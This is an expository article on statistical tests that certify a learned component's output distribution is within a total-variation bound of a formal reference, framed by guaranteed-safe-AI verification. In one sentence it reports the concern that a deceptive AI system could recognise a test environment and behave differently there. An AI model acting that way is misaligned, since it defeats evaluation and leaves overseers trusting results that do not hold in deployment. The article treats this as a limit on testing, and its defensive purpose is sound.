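# Testing whether a learned component matches a formal reference model within a distance bound

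## What it means to certify a learned component

Engineers often model an uncertain process by combining parts, each of which takes an input and returns a random output. One part might generate tomorrow's weather from today's, and another the spray of particles from a collision. When a part is slow or hard to write by hand, engineers can train a neural network to imitate it and use the network instead. Certifying the network means giving evidence, with a stated error rate, that its outputs follow nearly the same probability distribution as those of the part it replaces. This evidence comes from samples, analyzed with methods from statistics and from distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many samples such tests need. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2022) surveys this branch.

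Any such component is a stochastic map, a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. LibreTexts' *Introduction* to Markov chains retells a small example that Kemeny, Snell and Thompson invented, in which the map takes today's weather in the Land of Oz and returns a distribution for tomorrow's. After a nice day, rain and snow each have probability 1/2. After rain or snow, the same weather has probability 1/2, while a nice day and a switch between rain and snow each have probability 1/4. Lecture slides from Dartmouth show the map as three rows of three probabilities.

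Suppose that a user trusts this table. It is then the reference, written P. Someone trains a network on old weather records and offers it as a replacement. The network is the component, written Q, and Q(·|x) stands for its output distribution at input x. With invented figures for Q, the two might compare like this:

| Today | P: rain, nice, snow | Q: rain, nice, snow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
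| Rain | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Nice | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.49 | 0.02 |

A real user has the column for P and a stream of samples from Q, and has to judge the last column from those.

### Why a proof needs the two to match

A mismatch matters most when somebody has proved something about one of the two maps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of safety methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a stochastic map from a state of the world and an action to a distribution over next states and observations, or to a set of distributions where the modeller cannot commit to one. The specification gives every pair of AI policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates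 that value. Any proof it produces is relative to the world model. A proof about a model that contains P therefore does not cover the same model with Q in its place, or the reverse, until somebody bounds the distance between P and Q. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and a probabilistic model that domain experts have fully audited at level 3. Testing a learned component against an audited reference lets a modeller use a level 1 part while keeping some of the assurance of level 3.

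Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through a programme whose thesis, as of May 2026, is Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The thesis calls for a common modelling language for systems that mix classical components with neural ones. A typical specification in the thesis is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. The programme has moved money from machine-learning research to tooling. ARIA (2025) attributed this change to the pace of frontier AI, which it expected to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

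### Total variation distance

The distance in the table is total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions over a finite list of outcomes,

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

After a rainy day, Q differs from P by −0.03 for rain, +0.01 for nice weather and +0.02 for snow. The absolute values add up to 0.06, and half of that, 0.03, is the total variation (TV) distance. The event "no rain" has the widest gap because it includes every outcome that Q overrates. Its probability is 0.50 under P and 0.53 under Q. A TV distance of 0.03 therefore means that no event's probability differs by more than three percentage points between P and Q, whether or not the event was named in advance.

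The same limit holds for averages. Let f be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a crop that the weather destroys. From P to Q, its mean shifts by Σ_y f(y)(Q(y) − P(y)). This sum is largest when f equals 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the gap in probability for a single event, which is the TV. If rain destroys 0.2 of the crop, snow all of it and nice weather none, the expected loss after a rainy day is 0.35 under P and 0.364 under Q. The shift of 0.014 is well inside the limit.

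So if a proof shows that harm has probability at most 0.01 under P, the probability under Q is at most 0.01 + ε, where ε is the distance bound, the largest TV that the user will accept. An ε of 0.05 looks strict, but it would raise the bound on harm to 0.06, six times the bound proved under P. These figures apply to a single use of the component, and errors can add up over many steps.

Another reason to prefer TV, given by Canonne, is that processing the outputs, randomly or not, cannot increase it. This matters for a component inside a larger model because, whatever the rest of the model does with one output of Q, the distribution of the result stays within ε of the one P would have produced. However, TV can be too strict. For continuous outputs, testing in TV is impossible without further assumptions about the distributions.

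If a score f ranges from 0 to B, its mean can shift by up to B times the TV. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) addresses this problem for proofs that a controlled system reaches its target with probability 1. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a stochastic map from a state and an action to the next state.) The paper's certificate gives each state a number that must fall on average at every step until the system reaches the target. It uses the expected number of steps left, which falls by exactly 1 on average. A certificate computed on a learned model stays valid on the true one if Bη < 1, where B is the largest of these numbers and η is the sum of the absolute probability errors over the whole model.

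The condition held in four of the seven benchmarks. In a 100-state system, one rare transition pushed B to about 10,667, so a total error of only 0.01 made Bη greater than 100. Yet the certificate was valid on the true system in all seven, with an average fall of at least 0.5 per step. The bound is sound but can be far too pessimistic, because it multiplies the total error by the number for the single worst state.

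Conditional probabilities can differ greatly even when the TV distance is small. For example, a reference might assign probability 0.980 to dry weather, 0.018 to a shower and 0.002 to a flood, while a component assigns 0.980, 0.008 and 0.012. The TV distance is 0.01, but the probability of a flood, given that it is not dry, is 0.1 under the reference and 0.6 under the component. In general, if the TV distance is at most ε, a conditional probability can shift by as much as ε divided by the probability of the condition, which here is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If the condition has probability ε or less, the distance bound does not limit the shift at all.

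A learned model can also be wrong about whether an event is possible at all, even when it is close to the true system. Akshay and colleagues consider a system that can reach its target only through a transition of probability r. Until that transition appears in the sample, the system can't be distinguished from one that never reaches the target, and the total variation (TV) distance between the two at that state is only r. By their formula, seeing the transition with 95% probability takes about 3,000 samples if r is one in a thousand and about 3 million if it is one in a million. Since r is unknown, no sample size fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. They get a positive result only by assuming a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

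### Why passing an ordinary test certifies nothing

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may give reason to reject. In the ordinary test of fit, the null hypothesis is P = Q. The significance level, usually 0.05, is the maximum allowed probability of a false alarm, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. For the user of a component, the serious error is false acceptance, which means passing a component that lies outside the distance bound.

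The significance level does not limit the rate of false acceptance. For example, a test that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty has the conventional significance level of 0.05, but it passes any component, however bad, 95% of the time.

A sensible test with few samples can be nearly as uninformative. Under P, a nice day never follows another, so a user can sample Q's prediction for the day after a nice day and reject Q if any sample is nice. This rule never rejects a component that matches P exactly. But Q returns a nice day one time in ten, so it passes a five-sample test with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, although its distance of 0.10 is twice the bound of ε = 0.05. The user needs 29 samples to reduce the probability of false acceptance below 5%.

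No choice of test statistic can make up for having too few samples. Canonne proves that, for a single sample, the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test between distributions P and Q add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance. Drawing N independent samples increases this distance by at most a factor of N, so the two rates add up to at least 1 − N·TV(P, Q). With five samples and a distance of 0.10, any test with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 45% of the time.

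With plenty of data, the test has the opposite problem. A trained network will almost never equal P exactly, and with enough samples a good test of P = Q will reject it whether the distance is 0.0001 or 0.1. The result therefore depends on how much data the user collected, and anyone who wants the component to pass has a reason to collect little.

A certificate has to control false acceptance directly. Distribution tests are usually required to accept with probability at least 1 − δ if Q = P, and to reject with probability at least 1 − δ if the TV distance exceeds ε. The sample complexity is the number of samples N needed to do this. Theorists often set δ at 1/3, a high error rate that is easy to reduce. Canonne shows that a majority vote over 18 ln(1/δ) repetitions on fresh samples, rounded up, brings the error down to any δ, so δ = 0.01 takes 83 repetitions. Statisticians also use equivalence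 tests, whose null hypothesis is that P and Q differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that they are closer than that.

When ε = 0.05, the guarantee doesn't cover a component at distance 0.03. Such a component is neither an exact match nor outside the bound, so the test may pass or fail it. A tolerant test, which must also accept near matches like this one, typically needs many more samples. The probability 1 − δ describes the test procedure, not the chance that a component that has passed lies within the bound. That chance also depends on how many of the submitted components are bad.

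### Three choices that set the price

The work needed to certify a learned component depends first on what the user knows about the reference. If the reference P is a formula or a table, the user can compute P(y|x) for any outcome and needs samples only from the component Q. This is an identity test. Many references are simulators that produce outputs but no probabilities. The user must then sample from both P and Q and compare the two sets of samples, both of which are noisy. This is a two-sample test.

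Access to the component matters as much. The user can at least draw independent samples from it. Some interfaces also give the probability of each output, and some accept conditional queries, which return a sample restricted to chosen outcomes or to a chosen prefix. Canonne notes that both of these additions allow much more efficient tests than sampling alone.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, quantify the value of access in a related problem. An auditor checks a claim about a model's average pass rate over an unknown input distribution, with help from a model owner whom the auditor does not trust. To resolve a gap g in that average, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² inputs if they come from the field (unless the average is close to 0 or 1), but has to evaluate the model on only about 1/g of them. If the inputs come from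 a generator whose random seed the auditor and owner can choose, about 1/g calls to the generator also suffice. For g = 0.01, ignoring constants, the auditor needs 100 generated inputs instead of 10,000 field inputs. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people rarely want to know how a model performs on generated inputs.

A certificate must also specify the inputs for which its guarantee holds. It can bound the distance for each input separately or the average distance over the input distribution, from which the tester draws inputs. In the long run, 40% of days in Oz are rainy, 20% nice and 40% snowy, so the average distance between Q and P is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.04. With ε = 0.05, Q meets the average bound but fails the per-input bound, because the distance after a nice day is 0.10.

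The average distance is easy to test because it equals the TV distance between the input–output pairs that P and Q produce, so a single test on pairs covers all inputs together. But it guarantees little about any one input. If the average is α, the share of inputs with a distance above t can be as large as α/t. To promise that at most 1% of inputs exceed 0.05, the user must show that the average is at most 0.0005.

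A system may also seek out the inputs on which its learned component is wrong. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a warehouse delivery agent that has trained mostly in the main corridor. The agent identifies a rarely used shortcut as highly rewarding, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. The error would barely affect an average over past journeys, but the agent would take the shortcut. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the route as uncertified.

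Even without such an agent, inputs change between test and use. The distance at an input lies between 0 and 1, so if the inputs in use follow a distribution within TV distance d of the tested one, the average distance rises by at most d. But d is hard to know. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every empirical evaluation assumes test inputs are similar enough to those in deployment, that inputs drift over long periods, and that a deceptive system could recognise the test environment and behave differently in it.

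A guarantee for every input removes this dependence on the input distribution, and some proofs require one. *RECREG* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, estimates the probability of staying safe over H steps to within ε′, assuming that the learned model has a TV of at most ε′/H at every state and action. In Oz, a guarantee for every input takes three tests, each with a third of the permitted error rate. A component whose input is a real number would need infinitely many tests, and the user may never see the same input twice.

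## A component with a finite list of outcomes and a known reference

The simplest identity test uses a single input with K possible outcomes. The user has a table of the reference's probabilities and N independent samples from the component. Because the input is fixed, we can write the two probabilities of an outcome y as just P(y) and Q(y).

An obvious method is to learn Q by counting how often each outcome appears, then compute the TV distance between the observed frequencies and P. This takes far more samples than there are outcomes. If P is uniform over 10,000 outcomes, at least 8,000 of them have not appeared after 2,000 samples, so the observed frequencies are at least 0.8 away from P even when Q matches it exactly. On average, the observed frequencies lie within ½√(K/N) of Q. To separate an exact match from a distance of 0.25, the user can reject when the observed distance exceeds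 0.125, which is reliable with about 170,000 samples for these 10,000 outcomes. Canonne shows that learning a distribution to within ε takes (K + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, up to a constant factor, where δ is the error probability. A test can use far fewer samples because it only has to return a yes or a no, rather than K probabilities.

### Counting collisions

Suppose first that the reference is uniform, so that every outcome has probability 1/K. A collision is a pair of samples with the same outcome. N samples form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability Σ_y Q(y)². Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives a short proof that this probability is lowest when Q is uniform, and that any distance from uniform raises it:

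Σ_y Q(y)² = 1/K + Σ_y (Q(y) − 1/K)² ≥ 1/K + (1/K)·(Σ_y |Q(y) − 1/K|)² = (1 + 4·TV²)/K.

Expanding the square gives the first equality, and the inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. A component at distance ε or more therefore produces, on average, at least 1 + 4ε² times as many collisions as a uniform one. The test counts collisions and rejects if the count is above a threshold, such as halfway between the two expected values.

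With K = 10,000, a component that gives half of the outcomes probability 1.5/K and the other half 0.5/K has a TV distance of 0.25 from uniform. Its collision probability is 1.25/K, the minimum that the inequality allows at that distance. The error rates below are for the halfway threshold.

| Samples | Expected collisions, uniform | Expected collisions, Q | Standard deviation, uniform | False alarms | Misses |
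|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 27% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 199.9 | 249.9 | 14.1 | 4% | 6% |

With 500 samples, the gap of about three collisions is smaller than the ordinary fluctuation in the count, so the test can hardly distinguish the two. With 2,000 samples, the gap is 50 collisions and the fluctuation is only 14.

The gap grows in proportion to the number of pairs, roughly N²/2, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to N. The gap is about 2√2·ε²N/√K standard deviations, so N has to be some multiple of √K/ε². The square root appears because collisions become common once N reaches about √K, long before the samples cover the list, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

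This calculation covers one kind of mismatch, but a certificate has to cover all of them, and the collision count is much noisier when a component has a few very common outcomes. Goldreich and Ron, who proposed the test in 2000, could prove only that √K/ε⁴ samples suffice. In 2008 Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, reached √K/ε² with a related test, which counts the outcomes that appear exactly once and works only when N is well below K. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, then proved that the original collision test also achieves √K/ε², by bounding the variance of the count more tightly. At ε = 0.1, this is 100 times smaller than Goldreich and Ron's bound.

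Translated into TV distance, their theorem guarantees a correct answer with probability 3/4 from 800√K/ε² samples. In the example, where K = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is 1.28 million samples, more than learning the whole distribution would take. Most of them are unnecessary, because the proof's bounds are loose. Applying a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality with their exact variance formula shows that about 21,000 samples keep both error rates below 5% for every possible Q. That is about ten times the 2,000 samples in the table, but about an eighth of the number needed to learn the whole distribution.

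All of these figures assume that the samples are independent, and a collision count can detect only some kinds of dependence. A component that caches its answers or reuses a random seed will produce extra collisions and fail, even if each output taken alone is uniform. A component that works through the list in shuffled order, without repeats, produces no collisions and passes, so a count far below the expected value is also a warning of dependence.

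### References that are not uniform

Most references give some outcomes higher probability than others. One way to handle them is to reduce the problem to the uniform case with a method due to Goldreich, which Diakonikolas and colleagues describe as losing only a constant factor. In the Land of Oz, the reference after a rainy day gives rain probability 0.50 and nice weather and snow 0.25 each. The user splits rain into two outcomes, "rain A" and "rain B", and tosses a fair coin to label each rainy sample. Under P, the four outcomes are now equally likely. The component's probabilities of 0.47, 0.26 and 0.27 become 0.235, 0.235, 0.26 and 0.27, and the TV distance is still 0.03. The user can then count collisions. Probabilities that do not divide evenly need some rounding, which causes the constant-factor loss.

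A more direct method is to compare each outcome's count with its expected value. Pearson's chi-square test of 1900 does this, but the usual theory for setting its threshold assumes that N is large compared with K. Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath (2015), in *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions*, use a modified statistic that works with far fewer samples. Writing n_y for the number of samples with outcome y, it is

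Z = Σ_y [(n_y − N·P(y))² − n_y] / (N·P(y)).

The sum leaves out outcomes whose probability under P is below ε/(50K). The difference from Pearson's version is the subtraction of n_y. A count fluctuates around its expected value with a variance about equal to that value, so subtracting the count removes, on average, the part of the squared deviation that is due to chance. (For this to hold exactly, and to make the counts independent of each other, the analysis draws a random number of samples from a Poisson distribution with mean N.)

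The mean of Z is then N times the chi-square distance Σ_y (Q(y) − P(y))²/P(y), taken over the outcomes in the sum. If Q = P, the mean is zero. If the TV distance is at least ε, the mean is at least 0.96·Nε². Leaving out the rarest outcomes has little effect, because their total probability under P is at most ε/50. If their total probability under Q is much higher, the other outcomes must have less total probability under Q than under P, and that shortfall raises Z. The test accepts if Z is at most Nε²/10.

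When Q = P, each outcome adds 2 to the variance of Z, so the standard deviation is at most √(2K). The threshold Nε²/10 exceeds this noise once N is a sufficiently large multiple of √K/ε², so the required sample size grows at the same rate as for a uniform reference. If P is uniform and N is fixed, Z is a rescaled collision count. Acharya and colleagues prove that the rate holds for every reference on K outcomes, and that the test also accepts an imperfect component if its chi-square distance from P is small enough.

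For the rainy-day reference, the component's chi-square distance is 0.0009/0.50 + 0.0001/0.25 + 0.0004/0.25 = 0.0038. With 1,000 samples, Z would average 3.8, compared with a standard deviation of about 2.4 for a perfect component. After a nice day, P gives another nice day probability zero, so Z omits that outcome. The user should keep the separate rule of rejecting the component as soon as that outcome appears.

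### The price of a small error probability

These rates are for a fixed error probability such as 1/3. Testing a component with many inputs requires a much smaller error probability per test. If the user wants a guarantee for each of 1,000 inputs and accepts a 1% chance of any error, each test must have an error probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The majority-vote method needs 208 repetitions of the basic test for each input to achieve this.

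A better test avoids the repetitions. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) gives one that needs on the order of

(√(K·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples. When K is large, the first term dominates, and reducing δ to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the cost by about √11.5, or 3.4, before constants. No test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Its statistic is the TV distance between the observed frequencies and P, the same quantity that seemed useless with 2,000 samples and 10,000 outcomes. For a uniform reference and N ≤ K, this distance is the share of outcomes that have not appeared. It is large even for a perfect component, but by a predictable amount. In the example, about 8,187 outcomes should be missing after 2,000 samples if Q is uniform and about 8,228 if it is tilted, with a standard deviation of about 12. The statistic therefore separates the two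 cases about as well as counting collisions does. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) shows that the collision test can also reach high confidence in a single run, whereas earlier guarantees required several runs in parallel.

### Why no test needs fewer than √K/ε² samples

Paninski's lower bound applies to every test, whatever statistic it uses. The proof uses a large family of bad components that no test can distinguish from a uniform one until enough outcomes have repeated.

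Suppose we group the K outcomes into K/2 pairs and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which outcome gets probability (1 + 2ε)/K and which gets (1 − 2ε)/K. Every outcome's probability differs from 1/K by 2ε/K, so the TV distance from uniform is exactly ε however the coins land. With K = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, this produces 2^5000 different components, all with the probabilities 1.5/K and 0.5/K of the earlier example. A valid test must reject each of them with high probability, so it must also reject a randomly chosen one with high probability.

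Now consider what the samples reveal about a component chosen in this way. One sample reveals nothing, because the coin was as likely to raise its outcome as to lower it. A second sample from a different outcome pair reveals nothing either. Only when two samples fall in the same outcome pair is there any evidence. If Q is uniform, the two samples agree with probability ½. If Q is tilted, they agree with probability

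[(1 + 2ε)² + (1 − 2ε)²]/4 = ½ + 2ε².

The tester in effect distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + 2ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ tosses. Two samples share an outcome pair with probability 2/K, so N samples give about N²/K tosses. Setting N²/K equal to 1/ε⁴ gives N = √K/ε². In the example, 500 samples give 25 tosses. The expected numbers of heads, 12.5 for the fair coin and 15.6 for the biased one, are the collision counts in the table. With 2,000 samples, there are 400 tosses, and the expected numbers of heads are 200 for the fair coin and 250 for the biased one.

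The coin argument is informal because it treats the tosses as independent. Paninski's proof handles the dependence by measuring how far the joint distribution of all N samples is from uniform. Let M be the distribution of N samples drawn after the coins are tossed, and let U be the distribution of N uniform samples.

1. Relative to U, a component with given coin tosses makes a sequence of samples more or less likely by a product of N factors, each equal to 1 + 2ε or 1 − 2ε. M averages these products over all the coin tosses.
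2. The chi-square distance between M and U then equals the average of (1 + 8ε²S/K)^N − 1 over two independent sets of coin tosses. S is the number of outcome pairs that both sets tilt the same way, minus the number that they tilt in opposite ways.
3. S is a sum of K/2 fair plus-or-minus ones, so it is usually no larger than about √K. Using 1 + t ≤ e^t and averaging over S bounds the distance by exp(16N²ε⁴/K) − 1.
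4. The TV distance is at most half the square root of the chi-square distance. Since the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 − TV(M, U),

   false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − ½·√(exp(16N²ε⁴/K) − 1).

The right-hand side stays close to 1 until N approaches √K/(4ε²). For K = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, any test with 200 samples has error rates that add up to at least 73%, and keeping both rates at 5% takes at least 481 samples. The collision test needs about 2,000 samples for similar rates against the same family, so no other test could reduce the number of samples by more than a factor of about four.

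Small errors like these, spread over thousands of probabilities with no pattern to their signs, seem a plausible result of training a network on limited data. Canonne thinks that the worst cases in distribution testing are often quite natural. Errors with a known pattern take far fewer samples to find. If the component had raised the probabilities of the first 5,000 outcomes and lowered the rest, the first half of the list would have probability 0.75 instead of 0.50, and about 40 samples would be enough to notice. But the user would have to suspect that half of the list in advance. The test needs the factor √K in its sample count because it must also detect errors that nobody thought to look for.

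### Testing, comparing and learning

If P is a simulator and not a table, the user needs a two-sample test, and the number of samples required from each of P and Q rises to the larger of K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √K/ε². *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test that achieves this rate, which is the best possible up to a constant. More samples are needed because the user doesn't know which outcomes are common under P. When an outcome keeps appearing among Q's samples, a user with a table can subtract the number of repeats that P predicts, but a user with only a simulator has to draw samples from P to find out whether the outcome is also common there.

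The three rates compare as follows for ε = 0.1, without their constants.

| Outcomes K | Identity test, √K/ε² | Two-sample test | Learning Q, K/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 100,000,000 |

Having only samples from P makes little difference at these sizes. The term K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) dominates only when K exceeds 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 here, and even at a million outcomes it only roughly doubles the number of samples needed. The number needed for learning grows much faster with K, and at a million outcomes it is a thousand times the number needed for an identity test.

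When the list is short, though, learning may be the better choice. Oz has only three outcomes, so a test saves almost nothing. The observed frequencies also show how far Q is from P and on which outcomes they differ, while an identity test returns only pass or fail. If the component fails the test, the developer still has to find out why.

A bad component can be rejected without drawing the full number of samples. Canonne describes a doubling search, in which the user tests at ε = 1, then ½, ¼ and so on down to the required bound, and stops at the first rejection. The error probability for each stage has to shrink, for example to δ/(2(j + 1)²) at stage j (counting from zero), so that the total stays below δ. Most of the samples are used in the last stage the component reaches. A component at distance 0.4 will usually fail after a small fraction of the samples needed for ε = 0.01, while one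 that should pass has to go through every stage.

### A concentrated reference is cheaper

The rate √K/ε² is for the worst reference with K outcomes, which is the uniform one. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, work out the cost for each reference separately. They start from its probabilities and remove the single most likely outcome, along with the least likely outcomes up to a total probability proportional to ε. Writing P′ for what remains, the number of samples is, up to constants, the larger of 1/ε and

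‖P′‖_{2/3} / ε², where ‖P′‖_{2/3} = (Σ_y P′(y)^(2/3))^(3/2).

They give a test that succeeds with about this many samples and prove that no test can succeed with substantially fewer. The lower bound removes somewhat more of the tail than the upper bound does, which matters only for unusual references. For a uniform reference on K outcomes, the norm is close to √K, so the formula agrees with the earlier rate. References with other shapes can require far fewer samples. The figures below are for ε = 0.1, again without constants.

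| Reference | ‖P′‖_{2/3} | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million outcomes | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| A million outcomes, probability proportional to 1/rank | 320 | 32,000 |
| 99% spread evenly over 100 outcomes, 1% over the rest of a million | 10 | 1,000 |
| Probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, without end | 1 | 100 |

The third reference requires no more samples than a uniform one on 100 outcomes, although its list is 10,000 times as long. The fourth requires the fewest samples, even though it has infinitely many outcomes. The second, which roughly resembles word frequencies in a language, reduces the number only by a factor of three, because a long tail that carries much of the probability still requires many samples.

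Removing the two ends of the distribution is safe because large errors there can still be detected. If Q gives the most likely outcome too much or too little probability, the probabilities of the other outcomes must differ by at least as much in total, so they account for at least half of the total discrepancy. If the rare outcomes have a total probability of only ε/3 under P, but the differences between P and Q on those outcomes add up to ε, then Q must give them a total of at least 2ε/3. This is at least twice their probability under P, and a number of samples on the order of 1/ε will reveal it. The test therefore counts samples in the tail as a group.

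For the outcomes in between, Valiant and Valiant change the denominator of the chi-square statistic from P(y) to P(y)^(2/3), because dividing by tiny probabilities magnifies the noise from rare outcomes. In one of their examples, P gives two outcomes probability ¼ each and spreads the other half over 500,000 outcomes, each with probability one in a million. Q changes the two common probabilities to ⅛ and ⅜, an error that a few dozen samples would reveal if we looked at just those two outcomes. With about 10,000 samples, this error shifts Pearson's statistic by less than a fifth of its standard deviation. Subtracting n_y, as Acharya and colleagues do, raises the shift to about 1.25 standard deviations, and also using the new denominator raises it to dozens. Valiant and Valiant have no simple explanation for the exponent ⅔. Their reasoning from the test suggested ½ and their reasoning from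 the lower bound suggested ¾, but they found the right value by balancing the inequalities in the proof.

The number of samples needed depends only on P and ε, so someone certifying a component can estimate it for every input before running the component and see which rows of the reference table will need the most samples. But the theorem does not give numerical values for its constants, so it cannot by itself supply the N to write on a certificate. Simulating samples from P will show how often the test raises a false alarm, and simulating a few bad components, such as Paninski's tilted ones, will show how often it misses those. Showing that the miss rate is low for every component outside the bound still requires a proof with explicit constants, like the calculation that gave 21,000 samples for the collision test.

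## The same component when it only has to be close

A trained network almost never equals its reference exactly, so a guarantee that covers only exact matches doesn't help the developer in practice. A tolerant test uses two distances, ε1 and ε2. It must accept if the TV distance between Q and P is at most ε1 and reject if the distance is at least ε2, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the distance is between ε1 and ε2, the test may give either answer. The user's distance bound is ε2, and ε1 is how close the developer has to get to be confident of passing.

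When ε1 is a fixed fraction of ε2, such as half, this guarantee raises the number of samples needed from about √K to about K/log K. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2010 and 2011 that this many samples are enough and that no test can work with substantially fewer.

### Why close and far components can look the same

The table compares three components when the reference is uniform over K outcomes. Its last three columns show how often two, three or four samples all have the same outcome, relative to a component that matches the reference exactly.

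| Component | Probabilities, as multiples of 1/K | TV | Pairs | Triples | Fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | all 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close | one eighth 1.4, one eighth 0.6, the rest 1 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.2464 |
| Far | half 1.2, half 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.2416 |

A tolerant test with ε1 = 0.05 and ε2 = 0.1 has to accept the second component, which is close, and reject the third, which is far. Counting collisions cannot separate them, because both produce 4% more colliding pairs than an exact match. Counting triples does not help either, and the number of matching groups of four differs by only 0.4%. With a million outcomes, about 116,000 samples are enough to separate the exact component from the far one with 5% error rates. Separating the close one from the far one takes roughly 2 million, even for a test designed for this pair.

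Because the errors are on randomly chosen outcomes, as in Paninski's proof, all the useful information is in the fingerprint, which *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation* (2026) defines as a record of how many outcomes appeared once, twice and so on. The expected number of j-fold repeats depends on the sum Σ_y Q(y)^j, called the j-th moment. For pairs of this kind with the same first L moments, the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows like K^(L/(L+1)). An exact match and one of Paninski's tilted components share only the first moment, so the number grows like √K. The close and far components above share the first three, so it grows like K^(3/4).

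Matching more moments brings the exponent closer to 1, but it requires a wider spread of probabilities, and outcomes with high probability are easier to study. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) balances the two effects by matching a number of moments proportional to log K. The evidence from a single outcome's count then falls below 1/(20K), so all K counts together are not enough.

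Such pairs exist because TV distance depends on the absolute value |Q(y) − 1/K|, which has a corner at Q(y) = 1/K. Moments give only averages of polynomials in Q(y). If a low-degree polynomial closely approximated this function near the corner, a tester could work out the distance from a few moments. No low-degree polynomial does, so two components can have the same low moments but different distances.

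### What each degree of tolerance costs

Canonne and Jain's paper gives the cost for every combination of ε1 and ε2. Up to constants, any test needs at least

√K/ε2² + (K/log K) · max{ε1/ε2², (ε1/ε2²)²}

samples. The paper also gives a test that achieves this rate without the division by log K, provided that ε1 is below some fixed fraction of ε2. (The paper's distances are twice the TV distance, which changes only the constants.)

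The first term is the number of samples an ordinary identity test needs. The other two are the extra samples needed for tolerance, and they come from the way the test statistic measures error. Like the Z of Acharya and colleagues, the statistic adds up squared differences in counts, corrected for chance and rescaled, but it compares Q's counts with those in simulated samples from P and estimates the scale from separate samples. The same TV distance produces a low total if the errors are spread thinly over all outcomes and a high total if they fall on a few.

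When N is below K, a far component whose errors are spread thinly may score only about N²ε2²/K, while a close one whose errors are concentrated may score as much as Nε1. The far component scores higher only if N exceeds the linear term, K·ε1/ε2². When N is above K, the scale grows with the size of the error, which limits the close component's score to about N^(3/2)·ε1/√K. The far component then scores higher only if N exceeds the quadratic term, K·(ε1/ε2²)². The quadratic term is the larger of the two when ε1 exceeds ε2².

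For K = 10⁶ and ε2 = 0.1, the rates without their constants are as follows.

| ε1 | ε1/ε2² | Any test needs at least | Canonne and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 172,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1,900,000 | 25,100,000 |

In the last row, K/log K is about 72,400, and multiplying it by 5² gives 1.8 million. Older tests, which use about log K moments instead of two, match the lower figure to within a constant factor when ε1 is half of ε2.

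Tolerance requires no extra samples, again up to constants, if ε1 is at most the smaller of 1/√K and ε2/K^(1/4). Here these are 0.001 and 0.0032, so the limit is 0.001, a hundredth of the distance bound. The lower bound would allow a limit of up to about 0.012, and the true limit lies somewhere between. A developer can't count on getting the component within 0.001 of the reference model, because learning an arbitrary distribution over a million outcomes that accurately takes on the order of K/ε1² = 10¹² training samples.

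The test again needs fewer samples when the reference puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. Canonne and colleagues show that the linear term depends on the number of outcomes left after removing the rare ones, and the quadratic term on how hard the reference is to learn. If 99% of the probability is spread evenly over 100 of a million outcomes and the other 1% over the rest, the test at ε1 = 0.05 needs a few thousand samples instead of about 2 million.

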